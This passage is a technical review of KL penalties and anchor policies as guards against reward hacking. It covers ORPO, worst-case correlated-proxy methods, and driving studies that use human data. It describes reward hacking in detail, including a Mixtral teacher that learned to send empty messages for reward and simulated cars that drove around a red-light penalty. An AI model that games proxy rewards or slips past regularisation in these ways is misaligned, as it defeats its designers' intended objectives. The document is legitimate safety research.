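The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a single state it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log[ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

where the sum runs over the available actions. The divergence is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as the learner favours actions that the anchor rarely takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A learner that always takes an action to which the anchor gives a 5% chance is log(1/0.05), or 3 nats, away from it.

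For one decision, the learner solves

maximise Σ π(a) Q(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The temperature β sets how many points of reward one nat of departure costs. To find the best policy, define a candidate

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = β log[π\*(a)/π₀(a)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for Q(a) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

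β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The learner cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore proportional to the anchor policy times exp(Q/β). *Advantage-Weighted Regression* uses the same formula with the advantage in place of Q, which gives the same policy because V(s) is the same for every action in a state and cancels.

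Suppose the demonstrators at the fork take the short left corridor 5% of the time. The critic's value is 7 for left and 5 for right, so the penalised learner's odds of going left are exp(2/β) times the demonstrators' odds.

| Temperature | Odds of going left multiplied by | Share of trips to the left | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 1 | 5% | 4.85 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.62 |
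| 1 | 7.4 | 28% | 4.16 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 74% | 2.77 |

The Q-filter would have dropped the cautious demonstrations in every row, because the critic's estimate for them is 2 points lower. The KL penalty always applies, so at a temperature of 1 the learner still goes right on 72% of trips.

The anchor also needs to be fixed to keep the share of trips to the left at 28% however long training continues. Repeated rounds of exponential weighting at a temperature of 1 eventually sent nearly all trips to the left because each round started from the result of the last, so two rounds had the same effect as one at half the temperature.

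A large enough reward gap still outweighs the penalty. At a temperature of 1, the learner goes left on most trips once the gap exceeds log 19, or about 2.9 points. Suppose one courier in 1,000 walks past a person who has fallen, and stopping lowers the reward by 50 points. A learner at a temperature of 1 would almost always walk past. The designer would need a temperature of about 22 to keep the learner from walking past more than 1% of the time. The learner would then hardly correct small mistakes, since the odds of an error that lowers the reward by 1 point would fall by less than 5%.

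Like the filter, the penalty does not distinguish caution from error. If 95% of the demonstrators fumble the cup and lose 2 points for it, a learner at a temperature of 1 will fumble it 72% of the time.

If no demonstrator ever goes left and the anchor gives left a probability of zero, the formula keeps it at zero. Neural networks usually give such an action some small probability. If the anchor's probability of going left is one in a million, the learner goes left on about 7 trips in a million at a temperature of 1, but on 99.8% of trips at a temperature of 0.1.

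### The two directions of the KL term

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two policies determines which departures it penalises heavily. For example, a building might have two safe corridors that people use equally often and a third, containing the vase, that nobody uses. One learner takes each safe corridor on 45% of its trips and the third on 10%, so it sometimes breaks the vase. Another always uses the same safe corridor.

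| Learner | KL(learner ‖ people) | KL(people ‖ learner) |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes uses the vase corridor | Infinite | 0.11 |
| Always uses one safe corridor | 0.69 | Infinite |

The objective above puts the learner first in the KL divergence, so it severely penalises the learner for doing something that people never do. This suits prohibitions but is weaker for rare duties. If one courier in ten stops to help and the learner never does, the penalty is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats.

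Behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit an anchor, minimises the divergence in the other order, with the people first. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a good fit in that order does not make the anchor a safe substitute for the people. Suppose people never go left, but the fitted anchor gives left a 1% chance. The divergence in that order is only about 0.01 nats. A learner that also goes left on 1% of trips matches the anchor and incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

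### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks

The formula for one decision shows how far the learner moves from the anchor, but not whether the true objective suffers. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) connects the two. It starts from the idea that a designer usually imagines some ordinary behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the true objective under that behaviour. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible reward because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

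They call a specified reward a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true objective, ρ, is above zero across the states and actions that the anchor visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy scores lower on the true objective than the anchor. In the traffic simulation, cars trained only for average speed blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars waiting to join it stopped completely.

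The fork satisfies this definition. Suppose the anchor again goes left on 5% of trips, and the robot returns to the fork after each delivery so that we can compare average rewards per step. The two rewards differ only at the step that breaks the vase, which is about one step in 100, so their correlation is 0.99. Always going left raises the average specified reward from 1.04 to 2.33 but lowers the average true reward from 0.99 to 0.67. A high correlation under ordinary behaviour therefore gives no protection once the learner behaves differently.

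Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on what happens to the true objective:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ specified gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ]

Each gain is the learner's average reward minus the anchor's, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the anchor. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state-action pair. It is the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the anchor's, averaged over the learner's steps, minus 1. The bound applies only if the anchor also visits every state-action pair that the learner visits.

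For the robot that always goes left, the specified gain is 0.32 and the square-root term is 0.69, so the bound is −0.37. The actual change is −0.08. A learner that maximised the bound would keep the anchor's 5% share of left turns, because any larger share makes the bound negative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, so the method can do no better than keep the anchor policy.

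### Penalising the states as well as the actions

The χ² in this bound compares occupancy measures, the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. The KL penalty described earlier compares only the actions chosen in each state. The difference matters in long tasks, where small changes in action accumulate.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. The specified reward favours spending less on insulin, whereas the true objective measures the patient's health. A learner can give slightly less insulin than the anchor at every moment, so its actions look similar to the anchor's, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, into states the anchor rarely visits.

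A learner can stay close to the demonstrator's actions at each step and still end up in a bad state much more often. Suppose that on each step a demonstrator has a 1-in-1,000 chance of slipping into a bad state and staying there, and that the learner doubles this chance. The divergence between their actions is only about 0.0004 nats per step, but over 100 steps the chance of ending up in the bad state rises from about 10% to 18%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that, for almost any penalty on actions alone, there is a task in which the learner improves the penalised objective while the true objective falls.

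They also prefer χ² to KL because it reacts more strongly to rare behaviour. If the learner does something 100 times as often as the anchor, KL weights it by log 100, or 4.6, and χ² by 99. Their penalty, λ√χ², has an all-or-nothing effect on a choice between two corridors. If going left earns 2 more reward and the anchor goes left 5% of the time, the learner stays at exactly 5% when λ is above 0.44 and always goes left when λ is below it. With a KL penalty, the learner would go left more than 5% of the time at any λ.

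Nobody can calculate occupancy directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the anchor's. They subtract a penalty from the reward where the discriminator rates the learner's behaviour as unlike the anchor's. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

They tested it in five environments. The traffic anchor followed a common model of human driving. In the pandemic simulation, the learner sets lockdown levels, and the specified reward leaves out the political downsides of its decisions. A gridworld robot waters tomatoes but also earns specified reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The chatbot task uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of people's preferences supplies the reward. A small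 preference model served as the specified reward and a larger one as the true objective. The table shows true rewards, so higher (less negative) values are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
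| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that followed training without one. Penalties on actions barely improved on the anchor in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but penalties on occupancy helped in both, most clearly in the glucose task, where they recovered most of the benefit of training on the true reward.

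The pandemic task is the closest match to an unstated constraint, because its specified reward lacks a term. The penalties also achieved least on this task. The best variant, a KL penalty on the states alone, scored −10.24 and closed only about a fifth of the gap between the anchor and training on the true reward. Staying near the anchor limited the damage but gave the learner no information about which political costs to avoid.

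These figures are the medians of five runs at whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. A designer who knows only the specified reward cannot choose the strength that way, so the results show what the method can do when well tuned.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

ORPO optimises one particular specified reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has correlation ρ with the specified one under the anchor. They look for the policy whose worst score across all those rewards is as high as possible. After standardising the specified reward so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the anchor, they find that the worst case for a given policy is

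ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²)

where G is the policy's average specified reward on that scale. The formula resembles the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, but it subtracts G² from the divergence. At the fork, this changes the worst case for the robot that always goes left by less than 0.002.

Liu and colleagues also propose a linear version for designers who know which features could matter but not how much. It covers only rewards that are weighted sums of those features, which rules out many implausible ones. It also outputs the weights that would hurt the policy most, so a designer can see where the specified reward is vulnerable.

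They also found a practical weakness in ORPO. Its discriminator received too little training, and the learner still visited some states and actions that the anchor never did. They therefore included a version of ORPO with a fully trained discriminator. The table gives true rewards from their own runs. Their anchors score differently from those in the table above, especially in traffic (−1,004 against −2,280), so scores are comparable only within each table.

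| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, fully trained discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | not tested |
| Worst-case method | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear worst-case method | −675 | −9.90 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

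The worst-case methods generally did better on the worst-case scores they were designed to raise. Results on the true reward were mixed. ORPO scored highest in three of the five environments, but in the pandemic task the linear method did best and ORPO fell below the anchor, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition.

How to choose ρ remains unsolved, and the choice has a large effect. In the tomato task, the worst-case method scored 8.24 at ρ = 0.4, but 0.13 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.37 at ρ = 0.9, both far below the anchor's score. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst-case score and recommend starting with a moderate value. They also suggest estimating ρ by collecting true-reward scores for a sample of the anchor's behaviour.

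That estimate would fail with the most careful demonstrators. If all 100 people go right at the fork, the specified reward and the true objective agree on every recorded step, so the estimated correlation ρ is exactly 1. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula for the penalty's strength contains the factor √(1 − ρ²), which is then zero. The vase is then protected only by the condition that the learner never does anything the anchor never does, and a learner does not automatically satisfy that condition, as the under-trained discriminators showed.

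### When the anchor only predicts the demonstrator

Cohen and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies even to an ideal anchor fitted to unlimited data. Their anchor is a Bayesian predictor that averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, weighting each by how simple it is and how well it fits the recordings.

Such a predictor cannot rule out behaviour that the recordings never tested. For any hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that the demonstrator will maximise the reward. Until that event happens, the recordings fit both hypotheses equally well. The second has a lower prior weight only because it takes longer to describe. If it takes 20 more bits, its prior weight is about a millionth of the first one's.

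A learner can exploit that small weight. Suppose the event is a new sign above the corridors, and the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to people always going left once the sign is up. A learner that always goes left from then on incurs a total penalty of at most log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, however many trips it makes. After the first few left turns, the predictor assigns a high probability to more of them, so later ones add almost no penalty. At a temperature of 1 and a gain of 2 points per trip, the total gain exceeds the penalty after seven trips. An anchor that ignored the history and gave left a one-in-a-million chance every time would impose a penalty of 13.8 nats on every trip, which would always outweigh the 2-point gain.

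Cohen and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and whose total KL divergence from the predictor stays within a fixed limit. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and another number related to the learner's history. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

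The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that nobody could run, so its practical relevance depends on whether real models behave similarly. Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher. Another model scored how positive each student reply was, and that score was the reward. The training penalised the teacher for departing from the original Mixtral's predictions.

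The researchers first tried a constant penalty per nat of departure from the demonstrator. The penalty no longer restrained the learner once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the learner from making progress. They therefore allowed the learner a fixed total of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

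The teacher learned to send empty messages because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so silent exchanges collected reward quickly. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, then continued with little further divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it still used most of its budget trying. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The average divergence per token was lower in the longer conversations, so it was a poor guide to how much the behaviour had changed.

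A second language model compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 10-nat version 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time. The experiment was small, with three learners at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because it had earned much less reward. They acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment does not confirm the theorem's assumption that reward-maximising policies tend to be simple.

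Cohen and colleagues measured the teacher's silence and the judge's preference. We can only infer that the teacher lost a norm that people had demonstrated, because Mixtral learned from general text and not from recordings of careful teachers. Cohen and colleagues support this inference with a rough argument. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the learner stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people whose text the model had learned to predict.

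### What this means for language models

Cohen and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty of this kind. This may not be true of the reasoning models trained since then, so their argument applies only to current systems whose developers have kept the penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues' objection to penalising actions alone does not apply to a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time. The prompt comes from a fixed set and the answer ends the task, so the learner cannot drift into unfamiliar states, and penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy. With KL divergence, this holds even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ once developers train models over long conversations or with tools, where other people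 and programs affect what happens next.

In the chatbot test, χ² scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the anchor. The χ² results also varied less between runs. Because the true objective was a preference model, the test measured agreement with that model, not whether the chatbot kept any particular norm from its demonstrations.

To show that reward training made a model lose a norm it had learned from demonstrations, researchers would need to find the norm in the demonstrations, confirm that the model followed it before reward training, and then show that it stopped. Passing a test in a way the test's designers did not intend is not enough, because the demonstrations may never have displayed the norm, or the model may have failed to learn it from them.

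### Anchors away from the data

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an anchor that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that remains reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses put the chance of going left at 0%, 1% and 5%. The anchor then gives left 0% and right 95%, and it asks a person what to do in the remaining 5% of cases. If the true hypothesis is among those kept, no action gets a higher probability than the demonstrator would give it, so a penalty for departing from this anchor is at least as strict as one for departing from the demonstrator.

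In theory, the need for help falls over time, but nobody yet has a practical way to compute this anchor for a large model. Cohen and colleagues mention an ensemble of models as a possible approximation, but hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might lack an important hypothesis.

The anchors that robotics researchers commonly use can instead become more confident where they have no data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied neural networks that give a mean action μ₀ and a variance σ₀² for each state. Training fits both to the demonstrations but does not require the variance to be large elsewhere. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the variance fell almost to zero away from the demonstrations.

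This distorts the penalty because the KL divergence between two such policies contains the term (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²). If the learner's mean action differs from the anchor's by 0.1, the term is 0.5 when the anchor's standard deviation is 0.1 and 50 when it is 0.01. The penalty therefore pushes the learner hardest to copy the anchor where the anchor's mean action is only a guess. When Rudner and colleagues held an anchor's mean actions fixed and shrank its variance, the penalty and the training gradients grew sharply, and learning became unstable or stopped.

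Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They compared it with neural alternatives on the door task, using 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success. The anchors all had the same mean actions and differed only in variance. Learners succeeded at most 20% of the time with neural variance estimates and nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process. Neither using ensembles nor setting a minimum variance fixed the problem.

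These tests measured task success and did not include a constraint missing from the reward. For unstated constraints, the remedy may have a drawback. A Gaussian process anchor weakens the penalty in states the demonstrator never visited, which encourages the learner to explore them. That helps a robot hand learn to open a door, but at the fork it would make the untried left corridor easier to enter. With Cohen and colleagues' anchor, the learner would ask a person before going in.

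## Driving: what reward training loses and human data restores

Driving is a good test of anchor policies because recordings of people driving are plentiful, while much of what makes a driver considerate is hard to score. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset alone has 500,000 nine-second training scenes of traffic. Researchers have trained simulated cars on long and short rewards, with and without human recordings, which helps separate the effects of the reward from those of the recordings.

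### Unsafe preferences in published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and closely studied the reward functions in ten of them. One of their checks compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Any sensible person would prefer the parked car. The team could score both trips under nine of the ten reward functions, and the crash scored higher under seven of those.

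This happens when the reward for progress outweighs the penalty for a collision. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip, it earns 5 − 3 = 2, while the parked car earns 0. Raising the penalty to 105 correctly ranks the parked car higher, but driving still earns more than parking for any car that averages more than 105 kilometres between crashes.

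Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine rewards. Even under the strictest, a car could break even while crashing 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road standards don't apply. The rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so these results may not describe current practice.

Human demonstrations can include refusals to drive, for instance in severe weather. Seven of the nine rewards penalize collisions so lightly that an accurate critic would score refusing below setting out, even if the trip were certain to end in a crash halfway. Selective imitation would then discard the refusal as a mistake.

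Knox and colleagues argue that designers could start with a light penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. This is their reply to the concern that a heavy penalty might teach a clumsy learner never to move. In practice, designers seem to adjust rewards by trial and error. All eight research groups that told the team how they had chosen their rewards had tuned them until the trained car drove acceptably. Tuning removes faults that show up in the situations tested, but its effect elsewhere is unknown.

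Other omissions are harder to repair. A reward for progress alone doesn't account for passengers, so the car may accelerate and brake harshly. Obeying the law is hard to score because the penalties for breaking it include fines, lost time and prison, which have no common unit, and because the rules vary by region. Designers in 13 of the 19 publications instead rewarded habits that usually go with good driving. One of their reward functions penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

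### Which traffic rules self-play teaches

Self-play trains a policy in traffic made up of copies of itself, so the other drivers improve as it does. Given enough simulated experience, self-play is good at producing the rewarded behavior. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports agents that consistently stay on the road, avoid collisions and reach their targets, the three criteria their designers had specified.

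In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a reward with more terms. They trained a policy in their simulator, GIGAFLOW, over 1.6 billion kilometres without any human driving data. The reward favours reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and it penalises running red lights or stop signs and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. Each simulated driver had its own weights for these terms. Some learned to drive cautiously, others tended to run traffic lights, and a few would drive against the flow of traffic.

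The trained policy then drove through 44,097 scenes based on the Waymo recordings and had 187 collisions. The team judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. A learner can therefore drive safely without imitating anyone if its designers can write enough of the rules into the reward.

Benchmarks can omit rules too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the CARLA driving benchmark penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so a policy can raise its score by running them, and a high score is not evidence that it stops at red lights.

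In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu describe what happened when they left one of these rules out. They followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policy, but deliberately included no penalty for driving over a stop line. The map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu, and the team wanted cars to stop only when another vehicle had priority.

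CARLA does count stop signs, so the policy broke that rule often. The team watched recordings of 117 violations.

| What happened at the stop sign | Share of 117 violations |
|---|---|
| There was no vehicle that the car needed to yield to | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

In the largest group of cases, the car did what its designers wanted, but the benchmark applied a different rule. In the dangerous cases, the reward penalised collisions but not near misses, so a car could cut in front of another without penalty as long as they did not touch.

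The reward included a penalty for running red lights, but the policy sometimes ran them without triggering it. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations. They attributed about 84% to a mismatch between the two simulators, because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line during a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. A larger penalty would not have prevented this, because the detour never triggered it. The penalty was already at its maximum of 1 point, four times the reward for reaching a waypoint.

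GIGAFLOW's policy hardly ever runs red lights in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe its designers modelled the lights much as they did themselves. Sisask and colleagues' models were about a tenth of the size, and they suggest training larger models for longer as one remedy. But a stronger learner should be better at finding a detour that earns more reward, so GIGAFLOW's reward or maps may have differed in some detail that kept the detour from earning more.

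The team also tested priority between cars. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The policy had learned to avoid collisions but not which car should go first. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though it had priority. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter.

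The policy was also inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of people waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%.

The Tartu policy was trained without human demonstrations, so it did not learn these courtesies and then lose them. The study shows which rules a reward failed to teach, but does not establish whether demonstrations would have taught them. Sisask and colleagues suggest trying human data for the rules that are hardest to score. For example, they had not found a general way to calculate whether a car had yielded at a stop line, though a person watching can usually tell.

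### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) had already tried to fill such gaps with an anchor policy in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. Their reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A car that crashed or left the road disappeared from the scene and could no longer earn the reward. They deliberately left traffic rules and safe distances out of the reward so that these would have to come from the anchor, which they fitted to 30 minutes of human driving.

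Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the policy on 10,000 new scenes by letting it control one randomly chosen vehicle while the others replayed their recorded movements. The policy trained with the anchor collided in 14.7% of tests, compared with 27.3% for the one trained without it. The anchor driving alone had a similar collision rate, 14.4%, but reached its goal only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the policy trained with it. However, the policy trained with the anchor left the road more often than the one trained without it, in 9.3% of tests compared with 7.0%. They say it is unclear whether the penalty can make up for terms missing from the reward.

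Their slow simulator limited training to 200 scenes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with a much faster simulator and about 63 years of simulated driving. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The policy also received a fixed KL penalty for departing from the anchor. As before, it controlled one car among replayed human traffic. A collision counted as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

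| Human driving used for the anchor | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and the differences in results between 30 minutes and 30 hours of data were within the margin of error. The remaining crashes were also milder. Without an anchor to human data, about 50 of 213 at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With the anchor, about 1 of 62 did. An imitation learner trained on the full Waymo training set, about 52 days of driving, had an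 at-fault collision rate of 1.6%.

The other columns are less favourable. With 10 minutes of data, the learner caused fewer collisions but was involved in more overall, because collisions that were not its fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. Replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever happens, so they can run into a car that slows or stops where the original car did not. This may explain some of the rise, but the 10-minute anchor was also a poor driver, completing only 24% of trips without an incident on its own.

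The learner also left the road about twice as often with an anchor as without one. With 30 minutes of data, this cancelled out the reduction in collisions, so the share of trips without incident barely changed. The recordings may be part of the cause. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human trips through a coarse set of simulated movements, the cars left the road 1.2% of the time, close to the learner's rate. An anchor fitted to those trips would pass on these errors as well as the drivers' courteous behavior.

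*TerraZero* (2026), which trains driving policies without demonstrations, argues more broadly that such penalties tie the learner to recorded behaviour and keep it from exploring freely. The 30-minute anchor tied its learner fairly loosely, since the anchor completed 37% of trips without an incident and the learner completed 97%. *SPACeR* (2025), by contrast, anchors its policies to a large model of human driving, because policies that only maximise reward may behave in ways that other drivers cannot predict.

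### Why fewer collisions may not mean a recovered constraint

The reward already subtracts a point for a collision, so the drop in at-fault collisions is not evidence that the anchor restored something missing from the reward. Unfamiliar traffic was part of the problem. A policy trained among copies of itself can drive through a narrow gap because the copies can predict its moves and make room, but a replayed recording of a human-driven car does not make room. Without an anchor, the policy collided in 1.0% of trips among copies and 2.7% among human recordings. But the 30-minute anchor also reduced collisions among copies, to 0.2%, so unfamiliar traffic can be only part of the explanation.

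Speed is probably another part of it. Policies trained without an anchor finished their trips in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, while those trained with one took 64 steps. In videos of both, Cornelisse and colleagues saw the policies with an anchor keep longer following distances, cut in less and yield at junctions. The reward didn't specify any of these differences, so they are the closest thing in the study to an unstated constraint, although of them only pace was measured.

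The faster driver scores higher under this reward, even though it causes more collisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸ = 0.68, and reaching it after 64 steps is worth 0.53. Using the success rates in the table and deducting a full point for each collision or departure from the road, the policy without an anchor earns roughly 0.63 per trip and the one with 30 minutes of human data roughly 0.47. If the reward penalised only at-fault collisions, the penalty would have to be about 11 points before the slower driver scored higher. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in older rewards, which gave progress too much weight relative to crashes.

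These estimates are approximate because they use average trip lengths, but the gap is wide. An accurate critic would score the human pace as a mistake. The fixed penalty made the learner drive more like a person and reduced its specified return by about a quarter. Some of that loss came from leaving room for other road users, and some probably came from copying people who were in no hurry.

Replayed traffic also somewhat exaggerates the benefit. Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often and ran them twice, once with traffic replayed from human recordings and once with cars that adjust their speed by a simple formula to keep a safe gap. Both anchors in the table below come from policies trained on 50,000 scenes.

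| Anchor | At-fault collisions with recordings | At-fault collisions with reactive cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The anchors nearly halved at-fault collisions with cars replayed from recordings. They helped less when the other cars could respond, and the three-hour anchor made almost no difference there. The replayed cars can't respond and the reactive cars follow a formula, so neither column measures how the policy would interact with real drivers.

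The variety of training scenes mattered more than the anchor. In the same busy scenes with human recordings, a policy without an anchor caused collisions in 46.2% of trials after training on 10 scenes and in 4.9% after training on 50,000. A 30-minute anchor lowered the 10-scene rate only to 34.6%, so human data supplemented extensive practice but could not replace it.

The study also does not show whether an anchor would fix the failures seen in Tartu. Its metrics do not count red-light or stop-sign violations, and the inputs it lists for the policy include lanes, road edges and nearby vehicles but not the colour of traffic lights. A policy that does not observe a light's colour can learn to copy drivers' responses to it only through clues in how other cars move.

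### A penalty compared with nine terms or a filter

Cornelisse and colleagues present their human-data anchor as a replacement for long reward functions. They count nine individually tuned terms in GIGAFLOW's reward, while Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who built GIGAFLOW, call it minimalistic. Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers. Neither team compared a nine-term reward with an anchor based on 30 minutes of human driving, so we don't know which produces the more considerate driver.

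A written reward term applies wherever its condition holds, including in situations that no recording covers, but it can have a loophole like the stop line in Tartu. An anchor needs no definition of yielding, but it covers only what the recorded drivers did and the learner can observe. The anchor in both studies by Cornelisse is also weak against rare violations, such as occasionally driving around a red light, because the human policy comes first in the KL divergence, and that order barely penalises a learner for sometimes doing what people never do.

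The results also depend on the penalty being fixed: both studies apply it in every state the learner visits, regardless of how the critic rates the human action. GIGAFLOW filters its training data by advantage, but only to skip moments in its own experience where the choice of action made little difference, so the filter doesn't remove any examples of human caution.

With this reward and discount factor, a Q-filter would discard the human driver's action at most moments when the person drove more slowly than necessary to avoid a collision or stay on the road. The filtered learner might keep some of the reduction in collisions, since the critic scores those, but it should return to finishing in about 38 steps and lose the longer following distances. Cornelisse and colleagues have published their code, so others could replace the penalty with a filter and check whether the learner still drives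 at the slower pace.

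## Inferring the constraint from what the demonstrator declined to do

The fixed penalty in the driving studies pulled the learner towards everything the demonstrators did, whatever their reason. Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, tries to work out what the demonstrators were avoiding. It starts from the same comparison as the Q-filter. At the fork, the left corridor returns 7 points of specified reward and the demonstrated right corridor returns 5. The Q-filter ignores the demonstration because it earns 2 points less, whereas constraint inference treats the shortfall as evidence of a prohibition, since a competent person with nothing to avoid would have gone left.

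### The constrained decision problem

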